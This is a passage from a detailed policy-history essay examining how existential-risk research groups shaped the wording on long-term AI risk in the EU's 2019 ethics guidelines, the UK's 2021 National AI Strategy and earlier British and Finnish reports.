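The main thing lost from the draft was its explanation of how a self-improving machine might drift away from its designers' values, which let readers judge whether that was plausible. The final version only lists the concerns by name and says that many members "believe these to be unrealistic". The members had put their disagreement to the public as a question in the draft, but by April they were reporting which side was larger.

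The revised text also dropped the call for funding, replacing "invest resources" with "regular assessments". The members did not suggest who should carry out these assessments, a gap that Huw Price had warned the White House about in 2016.

Some of the edits favoured people who took the danger seriously. The members dropped the claims that the probability was very low and that the scenarios belonged to the very distant future. They kept the words "high-impact" and justified regular assessments by the combination of high impact and uncertainty. They also corrected a doubtful definition of a "black swan", a rare event with great consequences. In the draft, nobody could compute the probability of such an event, while in the final text people can estimate it, though only with high uncertainty.

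The footnote also names two things that the draft did not, "super-intelligence" and "transformative AI". By 2019 the first could have come from many sources. Open Philanthropy had popularised the second in 2016 for AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and researchers at FHI had taken it up. Hardly anybody outside that circle was using it as the name of a long-term concern, so someone who knew these groups' literature was still editing the passage after December. That person's contribution only added one more item to a list of things that many members doubted.

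Overall, the changes softened the language. The remaining passage comes close to mentioning the subject only to set it aside, though the members did ask for it to be raised again.

### Who wanted it cut?

Metzinger blamed industry for much of what went wrong with the guidelines. In *No red lines*, an April 2019 article based on interviews with members, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 of the 52 members as coming from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, or 26 including trade associations. They found only four experts in ethics.

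The charge is well supported on "red lines", uses of AI that the guidelines would have ruled out. Metzinger said that he and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the retailer Zalando, were assigned to define them. They ran workshops and proposed several, including citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. Industry members then pressed to remove the term, and it does not appear in the final text. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC gave a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the trade association DigitalEurope as a leading opponent. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

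The long-term passage has a different history. Klöver and Fanta report that the strongest objections came from two academics, Floridi and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum, who threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in. The journalists name no source for this and quote neither academic. They also write that the section "disappeared completely", but its heading and a shorter version of the text are on page 35.

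Even so, it is plausible that Floridi and Dignum objected. In a 2016 essay in *Aeon*, Floridi had called true AI "utterly implausible" and criticised people who worried about superintelligence for distracting the public from real problems. Both also had unusual leverage, because the draft's five principles came from a paper that Floridi had led and Dignum had co-written. If they had left, the group would have had to publish its ethical framework without the people who had contributed most to it. If the report is accurate, fellow ethicists did more than the technology companies to shrink the passage, though industry members may have been glad to agree.

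Floridi welcomed the guidelines in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that May, describing them as a clear benchmark for the responsible development of AI. To those who shared his view, shortening the passage made sense because the document was meant for engineers and managers, who could do nothing about a conscious machine.

Some commenters on the draft agreed. In *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch and several Swiss researchers, Loi, Gießler and colleagues (2019) complained that the draft gave no scientific basis for its assessment of long-term harm. They said that "merely hypothetical ideas" could weaken the respectability and practical value of the whole document. They also criticised industry's weight in the group, which they counted as 24 business members against five from civil society, so they were not defending industry.

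Their first complaint was fair. The draft's footnotes on AGI, consciousness and moral agents define the terms but cite no research, and the members offered no evidence that the probability was very low or the harm very high. Surveys of AI researchers on both questions were available by then. The lack of evidence was a reason to add references as well as a reason to cut, but the members added none. Metzinger's argument was also about how little was known. He conceded to the journalists that the scenarios were very unlikely but still thought it wrong to ignore them.

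Loi and colleagues' response alone does not show how many of the other 500 comments agreed with them.

 

AlgorithmWatch published the comment against the passage in February, and in April it published the English translation of the article in which Klöver and Fanta lamented the passage's removal.

Towards the end of the work, Metzinger brought in outside help. Häggström had commented on the draft in January, and the day after publication he wrote on his blog that he and Metzinger had prepared some text for the guidelines, "albeit unsuccessfully". His account is unusually believable because he was reporting a failure and had nothing to gain from it. He did not publish the text, so nobody can check whether a phrase or two survived, perhaps including "transformative AI". As a member, Metzinger could propose an outsider's text, but 51 other people had to accept it.

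In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and complained that they ignored long-term risks. He also counted AGI and artificial consciousness among the questions that the group had left unsolved. "Ignored" is too strong, since the subject had its own heading, but "unsolved" is accurate. He nevertheless told Times Higher Education that the guidelines were the "best thing we have on the planet right now", and he wanted the EU to spend an eighth of its AI research budget on the ethics of the technology.

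### What CSER told the expert group

CSER answered the consultation in a letter by Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield. The draft had included a specific request for views on self-improving AGI, a subject close to CSER's purpose, but Avin and Belfield did not mention it. They drew most of their suggestions from the 2018 *Malicious Use* report, which covers what criminals, terrorists and hostile states might do with AI within five years. They even warned against talking about AI in terms of a "robot apocalypse", and thought it might be more productive to describe AI as a technology with both good and bad uses.

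Perhaps they thought practical advice on security would be better received. They may also have expected Tallinn to raise longer-term concerns within the group. Whatever the reason, the letter cannot be the source of anything in the April passage on long-term concerns.

The letter does seem to have influenced the final section on security, where the members advise developers to consider how malicious people might abuse a system. One footnote refers to section 2.7 of the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, which Avin and Belfield had quoted. The next footnote recommends the *Malicious Use* report for possible measures and gives its authors as "Avin S., Brundage M.", although Brundage is the first author. A reader who had found the report independently would probably have put Brundage first. The order of the names and the pairing of the two references make the letter, or somebody at CSER, the most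 likely source.

Other suggestions are harder to trace:

- Red teaming means asking experts to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. Avin and Belfield recommended it, and the final glossary has an entry for it, which the draft glossary lacks. But the draft glossary had only five entries and a note that it was incomplete, and red teaming was already common in computer security.
- Protection for whistleblowers is in the final text. Loi and colleagues had pointed out that the draft did not mention it, so the members added it after December. Both letters had asked for it, and so may others.
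- Avin and Belfield praised the draft for listing robustness and safety among its ten requirements, and wrote that the two "work best as stand-alone requirements". The final list has seven requirements, one of which is "technical robustness and safety". The members kept both ideas and merged them.
- Proposals to monitor computer hardware, talent and data, as inspectors monitor nuclear material, and to assess the dangers of research before publishing it, have no visible counterpart in the final list of requirements.

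CSER posted its *Response to the European Commission’s High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) on its website on 26 February, after the group had held two of the meetings at which it planned to agree the text. The letter itself presumably arrived by the deadline of 1 February. Even if it was late, the group met again in the middle of March, when a footnote would still have been easy to add.

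The effect on the guidelines was therefore small and concerned computer security. It consisted of a citation and perhaps support for two measures that other people also wanted. CSER requested nothing on existential risk in its written advice, so the advice changed nothing on that subject.

### The claim about the White Paper

In February 2020 the Commission published its White Paper on AI, which set out options for a law. A comparison of the texts gives little support to the University of Cambridge's claim that CSER influenced the paper significantly through two submissions and talks with the expert group.

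The White Paper does not deal with AGI, superintelligence or existential risk. The dangers it lists at the start are opaque decisions, discrimination, intrusion into private life and criminal use. Criminal use is the closest to CSER's advice, but the Commission already had the idea. Avin and Belfield themselves quoted the Coordinated Plan of December 2018, in which the Commission promised to address the abuse of AI "for malicious purposes".

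The Commission's proposed requirements for high-risk AI cover training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. These follow the expert group's guidelines quite closely, and robustness had been important to CSER. But robustness and safety were both in the December draft before CSER wrote its letter, which begins by welcoming them. The Commission also proposed that independent bodies test high-risk products before companies sell them in the EU. CSER had asked for a risk assessment before researchers publish dangerous findings, which sounds similar but would apply to papers and code. EU law had also required checks on products such as medical devices and machinery for decades.

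One of the two submissions is evidently the letter of early 2019, but the university does not identify the other. CSER sent the Commission a second long response in June 2020, but it answered the consultation on the White Paper and came four months after the paper was published. If this is the second submission, it could have affected later legislation but not the document that the university names.

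The university also omits its best argument. It mentions Tallinn as a founder of CSER but not his seat in the expert group, which gave him far more opportunity for influence than a letter did. The assessment rules may explain the omission, since a case study must rest on research by the university's staff and Tallinn was not on the staff. The remaining evidence is the discussions with the expert group. They may have been as extensive as the university claims, but no published record shows what anybody said in them.

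Politics is a better explanation for the White Paper. In July 2019, while seeking the Commission presidency, Ursula von der Leyen promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI within her first 100 days. The White Paper appeared on her 81st day in office. Her officials already had the expert group's seven requirements and the EU's product-safety law, and could have written most of the text from those.

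Two members of the expert group, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, doubted that they had made much difference. In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, they asked whether the group's ethicists had served only as a fig leaf. They had wanted more from the Commission, so they were likely to be disappointed. But in the English version, Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, they called the testing of products before sale the strongest proposal in the Commission's paper.

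Metzinger and Coeckelbergh objected that the Commission wanted such tests only for high-risk AI. A system would normally count as high-risk if a company used it in a sensitive sector, such as health care or transport, and in a way that could cause significant harm. They thought this too crude, because a system outside the listed sectors could enter Europe unchecked and later do damage in a field nobody had expected. An AGI would be an extreme example because it would belong to no particular sector. The Commission's criteria were therefore poorly suited to the kind of system that the expert group had, a year earlier, described and then reduced to a footnote.

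## How did “non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence” enter the United Kingdom's 2021 AI strategy?

On 22 September 2021 the UK government presented Parliament with its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make the country "a global AI superpower". Most of it concerns skills, data, investment and regulation. On page 60 the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which it expects would change Britain and other countries in ways that nobody can predict.

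British ministers went further than the White House had in 2016 or the European expert group had in 2019 by stating their own position in the body of the strategy.

The best-supported explanation is that somebody in 10 Downing Street, the prime minister's office, was responsible for including the sentence. An adviser there, Logan Graham, had already published with researchers from the existential-risk groups, and he later claimed to have written the whole strategy. He was therefore probably involved, but no public record shows who chose the words.

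### The wording and the promises

The strategy mentions AGI twice. A passage called "The longer term" says that the machines people have promised since the 1950s have always remained "about 20 years away". But it still takes "the firm stance" that the government should watch the technology, treat AGI as a real possibility and steer AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". Its stated first concern is the economic and social effect of existing systems.

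The sentence about non-aligned AGI opens a later passage, at the end of the chapter on governance. The strategy then turns immediately to present dangers, such as deepfakes and attacks on infrastructure. It makes the Office for AI, the unit in charge of the strategy, responsible for coordinating work on long-term safety across government. It also commits the government to monitoring progress in AI more precisely and to considering "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue".

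The actions appear in two lists, which differ on long-term and catastrophic risks. In the numbered list that closes the chapter, action 9 is to "coordinate cross-government processes to accurately assess long term AI safety and risks". Action 10 is to work with national security, defence and leading researchers on "how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The summary table near the front instead includes a promise to set up "horizon scanning functions" within six months. Its version of action 10 is about which public-sector actions can "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". Somebody probably revised one list and forgot the other, which would mean officials were still adjusting these promises late in the work. The Office for AI published no consultation draft, so readers cannot tell which version is older.

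Neither action has a budget.

By 2021, only a fairly small community described machines as "aligned": MIRI, FHI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley, the safety teams at a few AI companies, and the people who read their work. Most of Whitehall would have associated "non-aligned" with countries that took neither side in the Cold War. An official unfamiliar with this literature would more naturally have written "unsafe" or "uncontrolled". Elsewhere in the same chapter, the drafters use "alignment" loosely to describe the Ministry of Defence's wish to respect the values of British society.

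The drafters do not seem to have copied a submission, however. Alignment researchers usually write "misaligned" or "unaligned" rather than "non-aligned", and Toby Ord uses "unaligned" in *The Precipice*. The drafters also say that AI could change the world long before any system "wakes up", whereas Nate Soares of MIRI had explicitly told the White House that he was not worried about machines waking up. The drafters either knew the ideas well and were simplifying them for ministers, or were working with a colleague who knew them less well. The grade is therefore "adopted idea", expressed in the groups' vocabulary.

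In its endnotes, the web version of the UK government's *National AI Strategy* cites two works to show that concern about "non-human-aligned systems" was not confined to the fringes of the field. The first is a 2016 magazine article, "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", which Russell wrote with Allan Dafoe, who later founded FHI's research group on AI governance. The article replied to a computer scientist who had argued that experts saw no such threat. The second is Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). A separate endnote on the phrase "human-aligned direction" cites a paper by GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, on the ethics of AI in its own work.

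The only traceable source for the vocabulary is Russell, who did not belong to any of the British groups. Anyone could have bought his book, but a drafter looking for a respectable reference on AI safety in 2021 would not easily have found a five-year-old magazine debate without knowing the subject or asking someone who did. In these passages the word "existential" appears only in the title of that debate. The drafters' own terms were "extreme" and "catastrophic" risks.

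### The official record

Two departments were responsible for the strategy, one for digital, culture, media and sport (DCMS) and one for business. The Office for AI, which they shared, published it. The secretaries of state, Nadine Dorries and Kwasi Kwarteng, signed the foreword, but Dorries had been in her post for only a week and is unlikely to have affected the text.

Outside advice came officially through the AI Council, a committee of people from business, universities and the public sector. The council's *Executive summary* (2021) of its roadmap, published on 6 January, called for a national strategy and made 16 recommendations, based on the views of its members and more than 100 other experts. They cover research money, skills, data, public trust, health, climate and defence. None mentions general AI or alignment. The council did want the government to "look to the horizon" and plan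 for the next 10 to 50 years, but in order to keep up with the science and preserve public confidence. The law firm CMS, in *“AI Roadmap”: UK AI Council calls for a national strategy*, noted that the council did not intend the roadmap as a draft.

The AI Council (2021) reported in May that its members had been holding round tables to inform the strategy and planned a survey. The Alan Turing Institute ran the survey in June, according to the OECD's entry for the *AI Ecosystem Survey Summary Report* (2025). It was open to people who research, develop, work with or use AI (C2D3, *Contribute to 'AI Council's National AI Strategy Ecosystem Survey'*), so researchers at the existential-risk groups may have answered it. But when the drafters cite the results, they are discussing skills. For example, 81 per cent of respondents saw significant barriers to recruiting and keeping the best people.

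The council discussed the strategy again on 9 September, 13 days before publication. According to the AI Council's *Minutes of the Previous Meeting* (2021), an official presented the vision, its three pillars and the actions under each. Members talked about timing, the coming spending review, the "overall narrative and themes", and how to make sure that every region benefited. The minutes contain nothing about AGI. The text must have been nearly finished by then, because officials could already sort the actions into short, medium and long term.

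Two of the members present might have welcomed the sentence. Lila Ibrahim was a senior executive at DeepMind, which was founded to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and had a team studying its safety. Marc Warner ran the AI company Faculty, and in 2023 he told the BBC that governments might eventually have to ban some very powerful systems. But Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor who was also present, has since compared AGI to an "artificial general vehicle" that would suit every journey. A committee with such different opinions was unlikely to have proposed the sentence collectively, and the minutes do not record what any individual member said.

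| 2021 | Document or event | Long-term or extreme risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January | AI Council's roadmap | Absent from its 16 recommendations |
| February | Government's reply to the Lords on AI | Absent |
| June | *Future Proof*, by FHI, CSER and CLTR staff | A main subject |
| July | Cabinet Office's call for evidence on national resilience | Existential risks recognised as a category |
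| 9 September | AI Council discusses the strategy | Absent from the minutes |
| 22 September | National AI Strategy | "Non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" |
| 27 September | CSER's evidence on resilience | Praise for the sentence |

The February reply proves little, because the peers had not asked about superintelligence. The idea most likely entered the text between March, when ministers announced that they would write a strategy, and early September.

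### "Future Proof" and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

CLTR and its co-authors published *Future Proof* in June, in the middle of that period. Its AI chapter called for better tracking of progress in AI research and more technical expertise in government. The strategy has close counterparts to both requests in the promise to monitor progress and in action 9, under which the Office for AI is to evaluate "technical expertise in government".

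Supporters of CLTR have cited the strategy as proof that the report influenced policy at the highest level. The report came out before the strategy, the two documents share two ideas, and both use the phrase "extreme risks". No official has confirmed the connection, though, and the ideas were not exclusive to CLTR. The White House had recommended monitoring AI milestones in 2016, and governments often conclude that they need more experts.

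There is even less evidence about meetings. CLTR's founders had both worked in government, so they could surely have reached the Office for AI. The British government publishes lists of outside meetings only for ministers, special advisers and the most senior civil servants, so a conversation between a think tank and the official writing a chapter would not appear. The published record would be the same whether CLTR advised on the passage in detail or not at all.

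CSER's interests also match the strategy. In August 2021 Jess Whittlestone, then at CSER, and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic published a proposal that governments build the capacity to measure AI progress. It came out less than two weeks before the council discussed the strategy. That was very late to introduce a new idea, though officials may have heard it from her earlier.

CSER sent its resilience evidence to the Cabinet Office on 27 September, five days after the strategy was published, so the evidence came too late to affect it but does show how CSER saw the matter at the time. In *Reconfiguring Resilience for Existential Risk*, Maas, Cooke and colleagues (2021) quoted the sentence on non-aligned AGI and commended the government for it. They added that research and monitoring infrastructure for AI had been "a key theme of CSER's work over the past years". They hinted at influence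 but did not claim any, and they had good reason to be polite because they were asking the same government for more.

Maas and colleagues also show that the Cabinet Office was already using similar vocabulary. They thanked it for recognising, in its July call for evidence, that "catastrophic, complex, and existential risks" need their own planning. Officials there would have had an interest in the AI strategy, which refers to the resilience strategy they were preparing. So at least one department was likely to support the passage when the drafts went round Whitehall.

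### Toby Ord and the prime minister's speech

Ord's biography says he has advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office, but gives no dates or subjects. The evidence that Downing Street knew his book is stronger. On the day the strategy came out, Boris Johnson told the UN General Assembly that humanity was like a teenager, just old enough to get into serious trouble, and credited the comparison to Ord.

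Johnson's argument was about climate change, though the coincidence is striking. He did not repeat Ord's estimate in *The Precipice* that unaligned AI has a one in ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe over the next century, a higher chance than Ord gives any other danger he considers. Johnson's speech shows that someone on his staff had read Ord or spoken to him, but it would be a guess to say that the same person worked on the AI strategy. If Ord had supplied the strategy's sentence, he would probably have written "unaligned" rather than "non-aligned".

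Johnson had also shown an interest in the subject before Ord's book came out. In September 2019 he asked the General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators sent back from the future". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI regulation, says that this "did not immediately translate into policy action".

### The Future Generations group

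The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations started with a proposal by Natalie Jones, a Cambridge doctoral student attached to CSER, and two co-authors. They wanted a body in Parliament to represent people not yet born. CSER researchers set the group up with MPs and peers and ran its secretariat for the first year. The University of Cambridge reports that the group held five events on managing technological risks and advised civil servants at DCMS.

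The university claimed to have advised DCMS, one of the two departments responsible for the AI strategy, in its submission to the 2021 research assessment, which counted only effects up to the end of 2020. The advice must therefore have come before the AI Council's roadmap and before ministers had promised a strategy, so it cannot have included comments on a draft. The university does not identify the subject of the advice, and DCMS also dealt with broadcasting, museums and sport. The group may have introduced a few officials to the idea of long-term risk.

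*The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a collection of essays for philanthropists, summarises the group's successes as described by its coordinator, Sam Hilton. With the equivalent of one person working for a year, the group had helped with Lord Bird's bill on future generations, started an inquiry into long-term policymaking, pressed for the Lords committee on extreme risks and attracted 75 parliamentarians. The list omits the AI strategy, but the book came out the same year and may have gone to press before the strategy was published. These successes were all in Parliament, which had no part in writing the strategy.

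### Secondees

Markus Anderljung is the clearest named link between existential-risk research and the government. He worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began inside the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to his professional biography, he was also seconded to the Cabinet Office as a senior policy specialist, but the biography doesn't give the dates or say what he worked on. The Cabinet Office was not one of the two departments that sponsored the strategy, although it would have seen the text during clearance.

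Anderljung later co-wrote *From Turing to Tomorrow*, which discusses the strategy. He and his co-authors judge that its regulatory focus was on bias, transparency and the labour market rather than on "potentially catastrophic risks". They mention the section on long-term safety in one sentence and do not say who wrote it. Someone eager to take credit could have done so there, but a former secondee also has reason to be discreet about colleagues, so his silence is weak evidence either way.

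Sandberg mentions secondments of FHI researchers without naming them, and it is even harder to establish where they worked. One of them may have worked in the Office for AI in the summer of 2021. The AI Council's September minutes list six officials from the Office, but not their previous employers.

### Ten Downing Street

Interest in the dangers of AGI had reached Downing Street well before the strategy. Dominic Cummings put "AGI safety" in the title of a blog post in March 2019, four months before he became Johnson's chief adviser. In January 2020 he advertised for data scientists and "weirdos and misfits" to work in Downing Street. He left in November 2020, too early to have edited the strategy, but some of the people who arrived in his time stayed on.

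Logan Graham says that he "conceived of and wrote the UK National AI Strategy". The claim appears in a CV that he gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives (Graham 2025), where he lists himself as a special adviser to the prime minister from July 2020 to July 2022, and as the lead adviser on AI. He had finished a doctorate in machine learning at Oxford in 2020. That year he was one of nearly 60 people who wrote *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper on how AI companies can let outsiders check their claims about safety. Miles Brundage, formerly of FHI, led the paper, and the others included Shahar Avin, Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, and Dafoe and Anderljung of FHI. Before he went into government, Graham therefore had a documented connection with the community that used the word "aligned".

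Some of the official record supports Graham's account. The AI Council's minutes for 9 September list him as an observer from 10DS, the data science team in Downing Street, so he was present when officials presented the strategy. Graham also says that he started a review of Britain's computing capacity and a scheme to recruit AI talent from abroad, and the strategy's actions include counterparts to both.

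However, Graham made this claim four years later, in a document meant to impress readers with his impact. "Conceived" is doubtful because the AI Council had publicly asked for a national strategy in January 2021, although Graham might have had the idea earlier and encouraged the council to ask. "Wrote" is probably too strong. The Office for AI had a deputy head for strategy who presented the work to the council, and ministers credited the council with a central role in gathering the evidence. Several passages, such as the one on technical standards, look like the work of specialists. But Graham claims credit for the strategy, not specifically for its sentence on AGI, so he was evidently not trying to look farsighted about this danger.

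His position also explains how so odd a phrase got through clearance, which the other explanations do not. Any department could have asked the Office for AI to replace "non-aligned" with something plainer, but officials find that harder when an adviser who speaks for the prime minister backs the passage. A think tank cannot protect a phrase in that way, and a secondee in another department can do so only a little.

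James W. Phillips, another adviser from this period, shared the interest, at least later. He advised Johnson on science and technology, and after leaving government he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI about the threat from superintelligence for *The Spectator*. In the interview, *Should we fear AI?*, they discuss why the danger can seem abstract. But it took place after the strategy was published, when such questions were common in the press, and it does not show what Phillips thought in 2021.

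Graham, or someone working with him, probably wrote the sentence or made sure it stayed. The evidence for any particular group as the source is weaker. *Future Proof* is the most plausible of the outside texts, because it was timely and its proposals resemble the strategy's actions. Russell's writing is the only literature the drafters are known to have used for the idea. An adviser with Graham's background could have written the passage without help from either, or he could have asked a friend at CSER, FHI or CLTR. An email between Downing Street and one of the groups, or an earlier draft from the Office for AI, could change this judgment considerably.

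### Criticism of the British network

The sentence on AGI attracted little criticism when it appeared. In *Innovation and opportunity*, a scholarly review of the strategy, Kazim, Almeida and colleagues (2021) read the strategy mainly as a "signalling" document, with innovation and opportunity at the forefront. On that reading, the sentence would also be a signal to researchers and AI companies that the government understood their concerns.

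Researchers inside these groups were already criticising the people behind such ideas. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*. They argued that research on existential risk relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian" outlook that few people share, in which the greatest loss from extinction would be an immense technological future. They thought a small and unrepresentative circle should not decide for everybody else which risks matter or how much to sacrifice to avoid them. They wanted a wider range of approaches and more democratic deliberation.

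Some writing by the network's supporters bears out part of this complaint. In *The Long View*, Natalie Cargill, who ran a service for wealthy donors, argued that a few dedicated philanthropists could permanently change whom humanity cares about. Hilton's chapter on the parliamentary group is titled "A Little Bit of Funding Goes a Long Way". Both authors were proud of how much influence a few people could have, and that influence worried Cremer and Kemp.

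Defenders answer the philosophical objection well. Ord's book gives several reasons for preventing extinction, and the simplest is that it would kill everyone now alive, which a minister can accept without a theory about distant galaxies. Their answer is weaker on who gets to advise ministers, because a sound argument can still reach the government through a narrow circle of acquaintances.

Two years later, in September 2023, Politico reported that people linked to effective altruism had gained influence over Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's plans for AI. Critics complained that this distracted from present harms, and others made the same complaint in Washington the next month. In a related academic critique in 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described how AI safety had grown through its own forums, fellowships and donors, which tended to reinforce its members' shared beliefs.

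People who take the danger seriously reply that the concern is no longer confined to a small group, if it ever was. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI, signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The British drafters had made the same defence in 2021 by citing Russell in their endnotes. Critics answer that company executives also signed, and that they benefit when governments believe their products are extremely powerful.

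The 2021 strategy gives little support to the charge that distant risks displaced present ones. Nine of its ten actions on governance would have made sense without the sentence on AGI, if the "catastrophic risks" in action 10 can include threats like attacks on infrastructure. The next policy paper on AI regulation came out in July 2022, the month Graham left Downing Street. In it, according to Ritchie and colleagues, the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks".

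## Did governments publish wording that outside groups had written?

The British government has never said who wrote its sentence on non-aligned AGI. The source of the wording is known for several other official publications of the period, because outside authors signed their text or legislators copied it from a list already online. Knowing the source does not show whether the governments agreed with the wording they published.

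A government commits itself to very little by printing a signed essay. Legislators who vote for a ready-made text endorse it, though they may risk nothing by doing so. Getting a phrase into an agency's own draft is much harder, because officials choose among many suggestions and have to defend the result under the agency's name.

### The essay in the chief scientist's report

In November 2014 Mark Walport, the UK Government Chief Scientific Adviser, released his first annual report, on innovation and risk, in two volumes. *Innovation* (Walport and Craig 2014) contains the Government Office for Science's own advice to policymakers. The longer companion volume consists of signed chapters and case studies by outsiders. The Oxford Martin School (2014), which housed FHI, announced that its experts had contributed.

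Beckstead and Ord, two Oxford philosophers at FHI, wrote Chapter 10, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014). It starts with Bostrom's definition of existential risk almost word for word. The main difference from the version given in *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*, a University of Oxford case study of Bostrom's influence, is that the chapter uses "humanity" instead of "Earth-originating intelligent life". This is graded as copied wording, and nobody concealed the source.

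Beckstead and Ord first argue that people now endanger themselves more than nature does. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 500 chance of wiping them out in each century, their chance of lasting this long would be (1 − 1/500) to the power of 2,000, which is below 2 per cent. The natural risk is therefore probably lower than 1 in 500 per century. The risk from nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss, since President Kennedy put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. Bostrom had co-written a paper on a weakness in this kind of reasoning, which he and his colleagues called the "anthropic shadow". People can only observe a past in which humanity survived, so that past may look safer than it was.

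Beckstead and Ord are more cautious about AI than their chapter's title suggests. They describe Müller and Bostrom's 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited researchers in the field. The median estimates were a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2050 and an 8 per cent chance that its effect on humanity would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". Beckstead and Ord warn readers not to take these numbers at face value, because only 29 of the 100 replied, AI researchers know how to build systems rather than how to forecast their social effects, and past predictions about AI have a mixed record.

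Beckstead and Ord then compare the survey with a 2009 panel of about 20 leading researchers convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The panel doubted that machines would escape human control and wanted to reassure the public. Beckstead and Ord object that it gave no reasons for its doubts and invited nobody who was worried. They conclude only that nobody could rule out a genuine risk, and they ask the government to include long-term risks from AI in its horizon scanning, the routine search for distant problems.

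Walport and Craig answer them in one paragraph of the shorter volume. They caution readers about the "Pandora's box" argument that a new technology may have unforeseen consequences "that may pose existential risks to the human race". They cite Beckstead and Ord on what they call a "very narrow class of risk", and agree that people must constantly scan the horizon for such events. They then say that Pandora's box opened when the earliest humans discovered fire.

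The phrase "existential risks" appeared in a British official's own text in 2014, but the mention mostly sets the matter aside, and the passage doesn't name AI. The advice to scan the horizon matches what Beckstead and Ord had asked for, but the government already had a horizon-scanning programme, so this rates as an adopted idea at most.

The essay's status is slightly ambiguous. A notice in the companion volume states that its contents "do not represent policy of any government or organisation". But Walport and Craig call the chapters the evidence base for the chief adviser's calls to action, which suggests a closer connection than publication alone. The contributors worked without pay, and some helped to shape the advice in discussions and meetings. Ian Goldin, who directed the Oxford Martin School, wrote another chapter, so he may have brought in Beckstead and Ord, but this is unconfirmed.

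There is little evidence that the government took its vocabulary from the essay. The next clear official use came in the Cabinet Office's call for evidence on national resilience in July 2021, nearly seven years later and under a different chief scientific adviser. CSER welcomed it but told the Cabinet Office that its approach to existential risks was not yet clear. By 2021 officials had lived through a pandemic and could have read Ord's book, and both are more obvious influences than the 2014 essay.

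### The report that Finland paid for

Finland's foreign ministry supported a longer text on the same subject, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance* (Farquhar, Halstead and colleagues, 2017). Its six authors included Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had testified to British MPs the year before, and Haydn Belfield, who later worked at CSER. They thank the ministry for its money and advice, but they wrote the report for the Global Priorities Project, which published it and kept the copyright. FHI ran the project jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the same Oxford circle. The launch took place at the Finnish Embassy in London, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders warned of existential risks in new report*.

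This report's authors worked mainly in Oxford, but the University of Cambridge lists "inspiring the Finnish government to commission the report" among CSER's achievements. Cambridge's evidence is a testimonial from a professor of international relations at Tampere University, not from the ministry. The Future of Humanity Institute described the work as its own collaboration with the Centre for Effective Altruism, sponsored by the ministry, and did not mention CSER. Both accounts could be true if somebody in Cambridge suggested the report to the Finns and people in Oxford wrote it. The report's acknowledgements include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Catherine Rhodes of CSER, along with several dozen others.

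The preparations are unusually well documented, and the record shows how AI dropped out of the recommendations. In February 2016 the project brought twenty academics and policymakers from five countries to Oxford for two days. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that its researchers and those at the project had mostly settled the broad aims beforehand. The participants proposed more than 140 concrete objectives to achieve those aims and ranked three highest: events on existential risk alongside conferences such as Davos, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for engineered pandemics. A workshop in Helsinki with Finnish government agencies followed, and then meetings at the Office of the President and with officials in policy planning and arms control.

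The published report makes three recommendations:

- Governments should agree on rules for research into geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate.
- International bodies should draw up and rehearse plans for severe engineered pandemics.
- Diplomats should build attention and support for reducing existential risk in general, for example through a declaration or a United Nations office.

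The pandemic plan from the first workshop survived. The conference events seem to have become the general call for attention, and the food prize disappeared. AI has a short section among the leading dangers, where Farquhar and colleagues explain what a superintelligence is and warn that it "could itself constitute an existential risk" if it arrives before researchers have solved certain technical problems. They cite a survey of AI experts, with caveats like those Beckstead and Ord had attached to theirs. None of the recommendations is specific to AI. Oxford's announcement doesn't mention AI, and names pandemics, extreme climate change and nuclear war as three of the most pressing risks.

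Diplomats already had treaties and agencies for disease and could imagine some for geoengineering, but they had nothing to amend for superintelligence. Farquhar and colleagues wrote that governments have few existing instruments for new and uncertain threats of this sort. That is probably also why a group that cared so much about AI proposed nothing on it to a foreign ministry.

As far as the public record shows, Finland's government did not use existential-risk language in its own AI policy, so the grade for AI is "no trace". The national AI programme that its economics ministry started in the same year was about competitiveness, public services and the future of work. The foreign ministry had paid for a text on existential risk and let an embassy be used for it, which helped its authors reach other diplomats, but the ministry never issued the text as its own.

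### California's vote for the Asilomar principles

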